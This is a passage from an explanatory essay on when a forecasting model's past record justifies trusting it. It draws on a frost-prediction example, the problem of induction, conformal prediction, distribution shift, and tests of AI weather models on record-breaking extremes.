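Step 2 is also unclear, because "the future will resemble the past" doesn't specify in which respects. In 1954 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to make this point. An object is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. If the first emerald examined after that date resembles the earlier ones in being grue, it will be blue rather than green.

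Suppose a second model gives the same forecasts as the grower's model up to and including tonight. From tomorrow, it gives one minus the grower's model's forecast, so when the grower's model forecasts 0.1, the second model forecasts 0.9. Their records so far are identical, including calibration, resolution and Brier score, so no test on past nights could favour either one.

Goodman argued that whether a rule includes a date depends on the vocabulary, so we can't reject the twin's rule just because it includes one and the model's doesn't. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise", so to them green would be the strange property, defined using a date. Goodman's solution was to restrict induction to "projectable" predicates, but it is hard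 to say which those are without assuming what we want to prove.

Huegerich offers a different solution. He imagines a rival prediction that the student's dumbbell weighs "thrine" pounds, meaning 3 pounds until 11 p.m. and 9 pounds afterwards. A person following the thrine rule must check the time before each prediction, but before 11 p.m. the check never changes the prediction. Huegerich concludes that the credit for the successful predictions belongs to the simpler rule without the check. By the same reasoning, the twin earns no credit for its reversal, which has never affected a forecast.

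This seems right about the twin, but a step that went unused during the record can still improve a model. Suppose the frost model includes a correction for snow on the ground, but no snow fell during the record. By Huegerich's rule, the record supports only the model without the correction. Yet physics gives good reason to expect colder nights over snow, so the grower should use the correction on the first snowy night. The twin's reversal is suspicious because nothing else we know about frost supports it.

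Rival rules needn't be so artificial. Suppose two formulas predict the minimum temperature from the evening temperature, one with a straight line and the other with a curve. Their predictions are almost the same for evenings between 6 and 12 °C but differ by two degrees for an evening at 1 °C. If every recorded evening was between 6 and 12 °C, the formulas have nearly identical forecasting records, and a forecaster can't use those records to choose between them on the first evening at 1 °C. Huegerich accepts that such cases exist and recommends caution about both methods until somebody has tested them where they disagree.

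### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, are mathematical results related to Hume's argument. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate them with someone who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Their example can be adapted to three nights, each with frost (F) or no frost (N), which gives eight possible histories. Two rules both predict no frost on the first night. After that, "same again" predicts whatever happened the night before, and "opposite" predicts the reverse.

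| History | Errors by "same again" | Errors by "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| NNN | 0 | 2 |
| NNF | 1 | 1 |
| NFN | 2 | 0 |
| NFF | 1 | 1 |
| FNN | 2 | 2 |
| FNF | 3 | 1 |
| FFN | 2 | 2 |
| FFF | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

Each rule makes 12 errors in 24 predictions, and so does every other possible rule. Whatever has happened so far, frost comes next in half of the remaining histories, so each prediction is wrong in half of them. In general, if we average over all possible worlds, weighted equally, every learning method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen.

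Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, which would include methods for choosing a model by its record. Cross-validation picks the model that best predicted data it was not trained on, and anti-cross-validation picks the one that did worst. In Wolpert's view, neither method has more formal justification than the other. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) similarly concludes that when two scientists use different learning methods, we have no *a priori* basis for preferring either one's hypothesis.

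Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that giving every history the same weight isn't neutral. If all eight histories are equally likely, then after two frosts a third frost has a 50% chance, and the same is true after a thousand. Equal weighting therefore means assuming that nobody can learn from experience. This is also a very strong assumption. Over 100 nights, it implies that the chance of 22 frosts or fewer is less than one in a hundred million, yet the grower's record had exactly 22. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz observes that someone who accepts these weights is certain in advance that the world is irregular.

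Wolpert replies that other ways of weighting the histories could favour bad methods just as easily as good ones, so anyone who uses a method should have to show that the real world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert is the one claiming that all methods are equivalent, so he has to justify the weights behind that claim. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign objective probabilities to whole worlds.

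A weaker claim holds without any weights. For every method that uses only data, there is some world in which it does badly and another method does well. For example, "Same again" gets every night wrong in the history FNF, while some other rule gets every night right. So every such method is biased towards some kinds of world. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) concludes that learning is possible only if we exclude some cases.

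According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, many standard algorithms already allow for this because they take as input both the data and a model that expresses the user's assumptions. For example, the grower might assume that the night's minimum temperature is roughly a linear function of the evening temperature. Given that assumption, learning theory can justify choosing the line that fits the data best over the one that fits worst, but it can't show that the assumption is true.

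### What exchangeability buys

Conformal prediction shows how much follows from assuming only exchangeability, which means that the order of the nights doesn't matter. Nights drawn from the urn are always exchangeable, so this assumption is no stronger than assuming that the nights are drawn from the urn.

Suppose the grower wants a range that will contain tonight's minimum temperature with 90 percent probability. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple method for this called split conformal prediction.

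1. The grower chooses a model that predicts the minimum temperature, such as the FAO's formula.
2. She takes 99 past nights that nobody used to fit the model and writes down the size of each error, ignoring its sign.
3. She sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as her margin. Say that it is 1.1 °C.
4. She adds and subtracts the margin from tonight's prediction. If the prediction is −1.4 °C, the range is −2.5 to −0.3 °C.

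With *n* past errors and a target of 1 − α, the margin is the error in position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up. If *C*(*X*) is the range for evening readings *X*, and *Y* now stands for the minimum temperature, the guarantee is

P(*Y* is in *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − α.

If the nights are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference, tonight's error is equally likely to have any rank, from smallest to largest, among the hundred errors that include it and the previous 99. The range contains the actual minimum exactly when tonight's error is among the smallest 90, which has a probability of 90/100, ignoring ties.

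The proof does not depend on the quality of the model. A poor model has large past errors, so its range is wide. With only eight past errors, the method would need the ninth smallest, which does not exist, so the only margin it can guarantee is infinite.

If exchangeability fails, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose a faulty thermometer makes each night's error larger than the last. Tonight's error will always be the largest of the hundred, so the range will never contain the actual minimum. Even when exchangeability holds, the 90 percent is the method's average success rate, as with a confidence interval. The rate for ranges based on the grower's particular 99 nights might be a few points higher or lower.

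### Coverage of individual nights

Coverage is the share of cases in which the range contains the outcome. Like calibration, the guarantee applies only to the average over all cases, so it can hide poor coverage in some groups. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Her ranges could be right for 95 percent of patients overall but for none of the patients under 25.

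The average can also be nearly useless for a decision. Suppose the grower uses the same method to calculate a lower limit that the temperature will stay above on at least 80 percent of nights. Her crop is damaged at −2.0 °C, so she heats only when the limit is below that temperature. If frost damages the crop on an unheated night, the temperature must have fallen below the limit, which happens on at most 20 nights in 100. But damaging frost comes on only 22 nights in 100, so 20 of those 22 frosts could fall on unheated nights and the guarantee would still hold.

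It would be better to have 90 percent coverage for each possible combination of evening readings. Barber and colleagues explain that, when readings vary continuously, no useful method can guarantee this without further assumptions. Suppose a method gives a finite range for tonight's readings. A second world could differ from ours only on nights with almost exactly these readings, when the temperature would always fall far outside that range. If such nights occur once in 100,000, a record of 99 nights would almost certainly include none, so the method would give the same range in both worlds and be wrong in the second. To guarantee 90 percent coverage in all such worlds, a method has to give ranges of infinite average length for nearly all readings.

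A compromise is to require 90 percent coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of all nights. The grower can achieve this by aiming for 99 percent coverage overall, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would make up at most a tenth of its nights. But her margin would be the largest of the 99 past errors. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee this coverage for all such groups at once with much narrower ranges. Narrower ranges are possible if she names a limited collection of groups in advance, as with multicalibration, or assumes that similar readings lead to similar temperatures.

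Probabilities have the same problem. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for estimating the average outcome in cases with given readings. For frost, that average is the probability that frost occurs.

### Guarantees when conditions drift

Some later methods drop exchangeability altogether. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the range after every outcome. Let α be the target miss rate, α*ₜ* the rate used to calculate the range on night *t*, and err*ₜ* equal to 1 if that range missed and 0 if it didn't. The rule is

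α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − err*ₜ*),

where γ is a small step size. Gibbs and Candès use 0.005 in their experiments. With a target of 0.1, each miss lowers α*ₜ* by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel one miss, so if α*ₜ* stays within fixed limits, about one night in ten must be a miss in the long run.

α*ₜ* stays within limits. If it falls below 0, the range becomes infinite and can't miss, so α*ₜ* rises again. If it goes above 1, the range becomes empty and always misses, so α*ₜ* falls. As a result, if α*ₜ* starts at 0.1, then for any sequence of weather, even one that an opponent chooses, the miss rate over *T* nights differs from 10 percent by at most 0.905/(0.005 × *T*), or 181/*T*.

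This guarantee tightens slowly. After 1,000 nights it only limits the miss rate to 28 percent or less, and the bound takes about 9,000 nights to come within two points of the target. A step size of 0.05 would bring it that close in 1,000 nights, but the ranges would fluctuate more. In practice the method can do much better than the bound. Gibbs and Candès tested it on daily price volatility for 12 stocks and found it performed well on all of them. A version without the adjustment failed badly on some, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

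*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the adaptive guarantee as weaker than the usual one, because it applies only to average coverage over the whole sequence. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, show that a method can meet this guarantee with ranges that contain no information about what it is forecasting. For example, a method can achieve exactly 90 percent coverage by giving a range that includes every temperature on nine nights out of ten and an empty range on the tenth.

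Liang and colleagues get a stronger result by assuming that the nights are independent, though their distribution may change. Their method restarts with recent data when it detects an unusual number of hits or misses. If the weather changes abruptly *N* times in *T* nights, the average gap between each night's true coverage and the target shrinks roughly in proportion to √((*N* + 1)/*T*). They prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. But if the weather keeps changing every few weeks, *N* grows along with *T* and the guaranteed limit on the gap never shrinks to zero. The method can also detect a change only after some errors, so it can't protect the grower on the first night after the weather changes.

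Protecting against the worst case can also reduce accuracy in stable weather. Ranges with a true miss rate of exactly 10 percent would miss about 100 times in 1,000 independent nights, give or take nine or ten. A method that always keeps the count much closer to 100 has to widen or narrow some ranges only to correct the count. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove that the effect on accuracy depends on how fast the tolerance, the allowed gap between the actual miss rate and 10 percent, shrinks as the number of nights, *T*, grows. If it shrinks no faster than 1/√*T*, a method can meet it in any weather and still do about as well in stable conditions as ordinary conformal prediction. If it shrinks faster, coverage on individual nights has to suffer.

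### Norton's local facts

All these guarantees rest on assumptions or don't cover tonight, so they don't answer Hume. Elliott Sober argued that Hume was wrong to look for a single assumption behind all reasoning from experience. He thought Hume had confused the claim that every induction requires some assumption with the claim that all inductions require the same one. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, just as everyone's having a mother doesn't mean that everyone has the same mother.

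John Norton argues in his material theory of induction that particular facts about the subject, not general rules, justify each induction. In his best-known example, a few samples of bismuth that melt at 271 °C are enough to show that all bismuth melts at that temperature, because samples of a chemical element generally share a melting point. A few samples of wax show much less, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. The two arguments have the same form, and one is stronger only because of the facts about bismuth and wax.

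Similarly, the grower's confidence might rest on the facts that the ground loses heat on clear, calm nights the same way every year, that nobody has moved the weather station, and that the firm hasn't altered the model. She can check these facts separately, and if one stops being true, she knows that her record may no longer apply. The facts also give her a reason to ignore the twin, because nothing known about frost suggests that it will reverse tomorrow.

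The main objection is that the grower learned these facts from experience too, so each needs its own local facts to support it. Thomas Kelly argued that Norton doesn't escape this regress. *Epistemic Engineering* (Feldbacher-Escamilla, 2019) describes an ancient version of the problem, attributed to the sceptic Agrippa. If someone keeps asking for reasons, the reasons either stop somewhere without support, go round in a circle or continue for ever. Norton avoids Hume's circle, but he still seems to need reasons that either stop without support or continue for ever.

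Samir Okasha finds the regress less troubling than Hume's original problem because people can at least test local assumptions, whereas they can't test a single assumption about the whole of nature. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think this settles the matter, though they agree that the local view is closer to how people justify their conclusions. Marc Lange objects that researchers have sometimes made inductions with very little background theory. A grower who uses a model that nobody understands is in a similar position, since she may have a long record but few facts about why the model has worked.

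### Schurz's meta-induction

In the 1930s, Hans Reichenbach argued that induction will succeed if any method can, without trying to prove that it will. Huegerich makes a similar argument about predictive methods. If some method can reliably predict frost, it must have succeeded so far, so a method with a uniquely good record is the only known candidate. If no method can, using this one does not reduce the chance of predicting reliably. Huegerich accepts that the argument is less clear-cut for probability forecasts, because a reliable model can have an unlucky record.

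However, the grower may still have something to lose by following the model, because she could instead heat every night without any forecast. If the model stops working, she could lose crops that the heaters would have saved. Heating every night also relies on past experience, though, in this case of heaters. Feldbacher-Escamilla adds that Reichenbach's argument is too permissive. Even if frequencies settle down in the long run, as the argument assumes, infinitely many methods would eventually find the right frequency, and those methods can disagree about tomorrow.

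Schurz's solution, meta-induction, is to apply induction to the methods themselves. The grower collects every forecasting method available to her, gives more weight to those that have done better so far, and uses the weighted average of their forecasts. In one standard version from machine learning, each method's weight is proportional to exp(−η × its total loss so far), where η controls how quickly the weights change. If each night's loss is the squared error of the forecast, the best choice of η for *N* methods and *T* nights gives

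average loss of the weighted forecast − average loss of the best method ≤ √(ln *N* / 2*T*).

This difference is called regret. With ten methods and 1,000 nights, η is about 0.14 and the bound is √(2.303/2,000), or about 0.034 a night. The total over all the nights is 34, half of which allows for not knowing at the start which method is best and half for reacting to lucky and unlucky nights. The bound requires no assumption about the weather and grows slowly with the number of methods, reaching only 0.059 a night for a thousand of them.

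If the best of the ten methods is the grower's model, with a Brier score of 0.114, the weighted forecast would score at most 0.148 over 1,000 nights, which is better than the 0.1716 of the forecaster who always says 0.22. Over 100 nights, the weighted forecast's score could exceed the model's by as much as 0.107, which would make it 0.221. If all ten methods are bad, the weighted forecast can be bad too. Feldbacher-Escamilla accepts that this justification is relative, and argues that a method can be justified by being the best available even if nobody can show that it will succeed.

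The bound also limits only the total, so it does not settle whether to rely on the forecast tomorrow. A total of 34 over 1,000 nights allows many nights on which the weighted forecast is badly wrong and the best method is right, and tomorrow could be one of them.

Suppose the twin is one of the ten methods, along with the grower's model, and the other eight have done so badly that they have almost no weight. The model and the twin have equal weights because their records are the same. If the model gives a 0.1 chance of frost tomorrow, the twin gives 0.9 and the weighted forecast is 0.5. The grower will therefore heat, although the model's forecast is well below her threshold. If the model stays calibrated, the twin will have only about a tenth of the model's weight after a month, and the loss from that month will be well within the bound. But the bound would also hold if the twin turned out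 to be right.

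## When conditions differ from those of the record

The grower can't prove that next spring will resemble past ones, but she can ask which differences would do harm. Statisticians call a change in conditions between the record and the model's use a distribution shift. Some shifts leave a calibrated model calibrated. Others introduce errors that she can correct with arithmetic, and some become apparent only after frost has destroyed fruit.

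### Three ways for a spring to be different

As before, let *X* be the evening's readings, including the humidity that the model ignores, and let *Y* be 1 if frost follows and 0 if it doesn't. We can split the probability of each combination in two ways:

P(*X*, *Y*) = P(*X*) × P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*Y*) × P(*X* | *Y*).

The mix of evenings, P(*X*), may change while the chance of frost after any given evening stays the same. A model that was right for every combination of readings would stay calibrated, because only the number of nights at each forecast would change. But the grower's model is right only on average. Of its 80 forecasts of 0.1, 20 came on dry nights, when frost followed 30 percent of the time, and 60 on moist nights, when it followed about 3 percent of the time. At the same rates, in a dry spring with 60 dry nights and 20 moist ones, frost would follow about 23 percent of the forecasts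 of 0.1, which is above her threshold of 0.2.

The base rate, P(*Y*), may change while frosty nights and frost-free nights each look the same as they used to. This is easier to imagine with a disease. In an epidemic, more of the people who visit a clinic are ill, but the ill ones have the usual symptoms. If the base rate goes from *b* to *b*′, the user can correct each forecast by adjusting its odds:

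new odds = old odds × [*b*′/(1 − *b*′)] ÷ [*b*/(1 − *b*)].

If frost came on 44 nights in 100 instead of 22, the multiplier would be about 2.8. A forecast of 0.1 has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. Multiplying these odds by 2.8 gives 0.31, which is a probability of 0.24.

The relation between readings and frost, P(*Y* | *X*), may also change in a way that no such formula describes. A neighbour's new wall might trap cold air among the trees, so that frost follows 30 percent of the forecasts of 0.1. A grower who follows the model would then spend 20,000 on fuel and lose 24 crops' worth of fruit, valued at 120,000.

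| What changes | Nights with a forecast of 0.1 | Share of those with frost | Cost of following the model for 100 nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 10% | 60,000 |
| Mix: most of the 0.1 nights are dry | 80 | 23% | 113,000 |
| Base rate: frost is twice as common | 68 | 24% | 112,000 |
| Relation: cold air collects in the orchard | 80 | 30% | 140,000 |

Heating every night costs 100,000 in every row. The model had saved the grower 40,000, but with any one of these changes she would do better to ignore it.

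The last two rows are easy to confuse. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, use COVID-19 as an example of a changed base rate. A model trained on patients from 2020 would treat a dry cough and a lost sense of smell as clear signs of infection, but those symptoms were less common with the variants of 2022. The example looks more like a changed relation, because the symptoms of infection had changed. Adjusting the forecasts for the number of infections would not fix them.

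### What each kind of data can reveal

Suppose that, early next spring, the grower has the evening readings but no reliable news of frost. The model gives a 0.7 chance of frost on 32 nights in 100, up from 20. Two explanations fit the readings equally well. If there are simply more cold, clear evenings and the forecasts are still right, she should expect about 29 frosts and can keep acting on the forecasts. If the base rate of frost has doubled, she should expect 44, and the forecasts of 0.1 are too low to act on.

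A count of frosts, even without their dates, would help her choose between 29 and 44. But the count can stay the same when the relation between forecasts and frosts changes. In the original record, 8 frosts followed forecasts of 0.1 and 14 followed forecasts of 0.7. If 16 followed the low forecasts and 6 the high ones, the total would still be 22, even though the model would be nearly useless.

Only forecasts paired with outcomes can show that the relation between them has changed, and these pairs take time to collect. Suppose the grower stops trusting the model if frost follows five or more of the next 20 forecasts of 0.1. If the nights are independent, she has about a 4 percent chance of abandoning a model that is still calibrated. If the true rate has risen to 30 percent, she has about a 76 percent chance of noticing. By then she will have lost an average of 10,000 more than if she had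 heated on all 20 nights. Paired data on rare events accumulate far more slowly, and there are none for an event that has never happened.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A change in the mix can introduce cases that the record doesn't contain. Climate scientists call weather a "gray swan" if it is physically possible but absent from the historical record. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created such cases artificially. They used different versions of the weather record from 1979 to 2015 to train FourCastNet, an AI weather model that learns from past weather and contains no physics equations.

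Sun and colleagues trained five copies of the model on each of three versions of the data. The first version was complete. The second left out every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all the cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, because stronger storms have lower pressure. This removed a quarter of the data, so the third version left out a random quarter but kept all the strong storms. If the model did badly only when trained without the strong storms, the smaller amount of data couldn't be the reason. The researchers tested the copies on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

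The copies trained on strong storms forecast the new ones fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength, while the copies trained without strong storms failed. Category 5 storms in this dataset have pressures below 970 hectopascals, but the failed forecasts barely went below 980. When Sun and colleagues started the forecasts from a storm that was already very strong, the model predicted that it would weaken towards the range in its training data. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the forecast indicated an error.

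A user couldn't have predicted this from the model's general record. The model's scores for global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones were similar whether or not its training data included strong storms. It also forecast the strong storms' paths about as well, because large-scale winds steer cyclones and those winds aren't rare. This is a real case of the problem described in the last section, where two formulas agree on every recorded evening but differ at 1 °C.

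The model could apply some of what it learned about strong storms in one ocean basin to another. Sun and colleagues also removed strong storms from the training data for only one basin, either the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific, and tested the model there. This version forecast that all the storms would intensify, and many of its forecasts fell well below 970 hectopascals. On 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, it did about as well as the model trained on complete data. But strong winter storms outside the tropics, which can have equally low pressures, had not helped at all. Winds and pressures are related differently in those storms, so similar pressures alone weren't enough.

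The experiment is unusually clean because the researchers controlled what the model had seen. But it covers only one model, which is now old. Sun and colleagues expect the result to hold for newer models that learn in the same way, but they present this as speculation.

In April 2024, an average of 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours around Dubai, when the most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. Similar storms with as much rain or more had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and the models had probably learned from those. They call this "translocation" and found no evidence of "extrapolation", or learning about strong events from weaker ones. The evidence for translocation is indirect, because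 retraining these models from scratch without the similar storms would have cost too much. A third model, FuXi, forecast less than 33 mm, so having similar storms in the training data doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

Whether a case is new depends on the data used to fit the model. A night colder than any on record in the grower's valley might be within the range of the data for a model fitted to colder valleys, but it would be outside that range for a model fitted only to readings from her own thermometer.

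### Record-breaking weather and live forecasts

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested more kinds of weather. They found the most extreme temperatures and winds from 1979 to 2017 for each month of the year at every point on a global grid, then collected every value from 2018 and 2020 that broke one of these records. 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave could set records at many neighbouring points. They compared AI models with the leading physics-based model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

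Most of the AI models were more accurate than the physics-based model across all weather, but the physics-based model was better on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted temperatures that were too low for record heat and too high for record cold. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near it. They also forecast too few records.

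Testing models only on cases with extreme outcomes can be unfair, because a model that constantly predicts disaster will look good. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast, rather than the outcome, broke the previous record, and the physics-based model still did better. The AI models in this study give a single best guess, which tends to smooth out extremes. Zhang and colleagues think newer models that give probabilities probably have similar trouble, but did not test any.

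Newer models have done better, at least for cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that has issued public forecasts since June 2025 and that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have begun to use. In tests on the storms of 2023 and 2024, its five-day forecasts of storm position were off by an average of 230 km, compared with 370 km for the European Centre's system. Its wind speed forecasts were more accurate than those of a specialised American model. The paper also reports that the model's probabilities of hurricane-force wind were more useful than the European Centre's to users whatever their cost-loss ratio, though they were slightly overconfident for the strongest winds.

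Most of the article's writers work for the developer, and they argue that their results challenge the view that machine learning does badly on extremes. They got those results partly by adding a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones to the training data and by retraining the model for each test year on all data through the end of the previous year. This fits the diagnosis from the FourCastNet experiment that the model lacked examples, but it doesn't show how the developer's model would handle a storm stronger than any in the database.

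In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues at the French institute INRIA and the insurer AXA have since tested a closely related Google model, FGN, on the cyclones of 2025. For about 90 percent of 41 storms, FGN gave better probabilities for the storm's position than the European Centre's physics-based system. But FGN's probabilities still had calibration errors, and its peak winds were too weak, while those of the physics-based system were closer to the reference data. The study looked only at periods when a cyclone occurred, so it can't show how often FGN raises false alarms.

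The same pattern appears among forecasts of storm tracks. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. An official deciding which stretch of coast to evacuate might reasonably rely on an AI forecast of the track and still want a physics-based forecast of the peak wind. Alet and colleagues found that a weighted average of their model and the Hurricane Center's existing combination of models beat that combination by 28 percent on tracks and 6 percent on wind speed. They take the wind result as a sign that the older models still add a good deal.

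### A hospital warning system and banks' loss limits

A model can also fail on ordinary cases when it is used in a new place. Freiesleben and Grote give two medical examples. One model diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays partly by using irrelevant details, such as hooks at the edges of the images, which needn't indicate the same diagnosis in another hospital. Another matched qualified eye doctors at detecting diabetic eye disease, but in Thai clinics it couldn't grade many photographs because the lighting was poor. The clinics at least knew about the second problem, since the model returned no grade.

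The best-known case of a model that kept producing scores under different conditions is a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes hospital records software, supplied it to hundreds of American hospitals. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how often a patient with sepsis got a higher score than a patient without it. Guessing would give 50 percent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent, but in Michigan it was 63 percent. At the alert level the hospital used, the system raised an alarm for 18 percent of all patients and still missed two thirds of those with sepsis.

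We can't attribute this result to a changed mix of patients alone, because Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. To find out whether to rely on the alerts, a hospital needed to test them on its own patients, but it didn't need to know what caused the result. In 2022, the news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

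In 2007, banks discovered that market conditions had changed over time. With a correct model of the kind described earlier, losses exceed the model's limit about 2.5 times a year. UBS reported 29 such breaches for 2007. That August, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If daily returns followed a bell curve with the assumed spread, we would not expect even one such day in the lifetime of the universe. The sensible conclusion is that the assumed curve, which the banks had estimated largely from calm years, was wrong.

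Thompson and Smith (2019) point out in *Escape from model-land* that a type of economic model popular with central banks didn't include a financial sector. A banking collapse may therefore have been impossible in the model, however much data it had about the variables it did include.

### Weather-like and climate-like tasks

Thompson and Smith call the imaginary world in which a model's assumptions are all true "model-land". People stay in it when they treat the frequencies in a simulation as real probabilities without asking how the simulation relates to the world. In model-land, events the model can't produce have zero probability. Thompson and Smith call these events "Big Surprises" and think they happen far too often in meteorology, geology and economics to ignore.

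How to find out where a model works depends on the task. In a weather-like task, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature or the closing price of oil, the same model makes hundreds or thousands of forecasts, and the outcome of each arrives long before anyone replaces the model. Repeated tests on outcomes the model hasn't seen then show where it works and where it doesn't. For instance, a detailed weather forecast for a date a year from now contains less information than a list of past temperatures for that date, so there is no reason to use the forecast.

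In a climate-like task, there may be only one forecast, or the model may be obsolete before the outcome is known. Examples include forecasting how the euro would respond if Greece left it and how hot it will be in 2100. The grower faces a task like this if she needs to know how often frost will come in the 2050s before planting a variety that will stand for thirty years. She can't escape model-land by testing forecasts against outcomes, so Thompson and Smith recommend expert judgement about how far the model resembles reality and a clear statement of what the model can't do.

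Thompson and Smith have a mathematical reason for thinking that simulations need this correction. In the familiar butterfly effect, a tiny error in the starting conditions leads to a large error later. Forecasters deal with it by running the model many times from slightly different starting points and treating the spread of results as a probability. Thompson and Smith argue that a tiny error in the model's equations can also lead to a large error later, and they call this the "hawkmoth effect". Varying the starting point doesn't account for errors in the equations, so the simulated probabilities may be precise but wrong. The argument doesn't establish how soon this happens, and they accept that an imperfect model can remain useful for quite a long time.

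Their contrast is useful, but the FourCastNet experiment suggests that it doesn't divide models neatly into two groups. Weather forecasting is a clear example of a weather-like task, and the version trained without strong storms would have built up an excellent record over thousands of forecasts, but that record was no guide to how well it would forecast a Category 5 storm. A frequently tested model can still face a climate-like task when conditions are unusual. Sometimes the user can tell that this has happened because the readings fall outside the range of the data. Thompson and Smith's own forecasting systems show a "purple light" in such cases to warn users not to interpret the output as usual.

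### Can expert judgement bear the weight?

Thompson and Smith's main example comes from the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. In climate models, 90 percent of the simulated global temperatures for the end of the century fell within a certain range. The panel's experts judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling within it. Their judgment raises the estimated chance of a temperature outside the range from 10 percent to about 33 percent, a larger change than most refinements of the models could produce.

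Nobody can check the two-thirds, because a task with too few outcomes to test the model also has too few to test the experts who correct it. Thompson and Smith mention formal procedures for collecting expert opinion, such as Roger Cooke's, which gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. But anyone who uses Cooke's procedure has to assume that skill on those questions carries over to the one that matters, which is the same problem the grower had with the model.

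Experts have a mixed forecasting record. Murphy and Winkler found in the 1970s that American weather forecasters, who learned within a day whether they had been right, gave well-calibrated probabilities of rain. Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, published in 2005, found that simple statistical extrapolation did better than the experts. So judgement seems most reliable where people get quick and frequent feedback, which is also where testing the model would have been enough.

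The experts are not independent of the models either. Thompson and Smith note that the scientists who judged the climate range had worked on the simulations. This might make them trust the models too much, or make them unusually aware of the models' faults.

Still, judgement is unavoidable. Thompson and Smith argue that taking a simulation at face value is also an expert judgement, because it assumes that the model's structure is perfect. We know it isn't, and an uncertain estimate of the error seems better than an estimate of zero. Even relying on a model with a record like a weather model's requires somebody to judge that the tests were good enough.

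The experts' judgement also doesn't need to be exact. Suppose a planner can buy protection against any temperature outside the climate models' range. The chance of needing it is 0.1 if the range is taken at face value, and about 0.33 according to the experts. The planner should buy the protection if it costs a twentieth of the loss it would prevent, and refuse it if it costs half, whichever figure is used. The experts' figure changes the decision only when the ratio of cost to loss is between 0.1 and 0.33, and at a ratio of 0.3 it would have to be quite accurate. I think expert judgement can support the claim that the models' range is too narrow, and can settle decisions that aren't close, but it can't make a figure for 2100 as trustworthy as one backed by a record of a thousand outcomes.

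Thompson and Smith add that experts can sometimes help most by rejecting a model, and they call it "a nonsense" to use a misleading forecast because it is the best available. Working with a group of humanitarian charities, they found that heatwave forecasts for Pakistan were good enough several days ahead to justify releasing money early. They expect forecasts of some other hazards to contain almost no information, in which case they think the charities should decide on social and practical grounds.

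### What a robustness test covers

People often call a model robust without saying what it is robust to. Freiesleben and Grote think that the word means little until one names four things. The target is what should stay stable, and the modifier is what might change. The domain is the set of changes to consider, and the tolerance is how much the target may move. If *T* is the target, *M* the modifier, *D* the domain and α the tolerance, the target is robust when

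distance(*T*, *T* after setting *M* to *m*) ≤ α for every *m* in *D*.

In the orchard, the target could be the cost of following the model for 100 nights, which was 60,000. The modifier could be the share of nights with a 0.1 forecast that have dry air, which was 25 percent. Heating every night costs 100,000, so the grower might tolerate a change of up to 40,000. If 60 percent of the nights with a 0.1 forecast were dry, following the model would cost about 97,000, so the model is robust for any share from zero to 60 percent. At 75 percent, the cost would be 113,000, and the model would fail.

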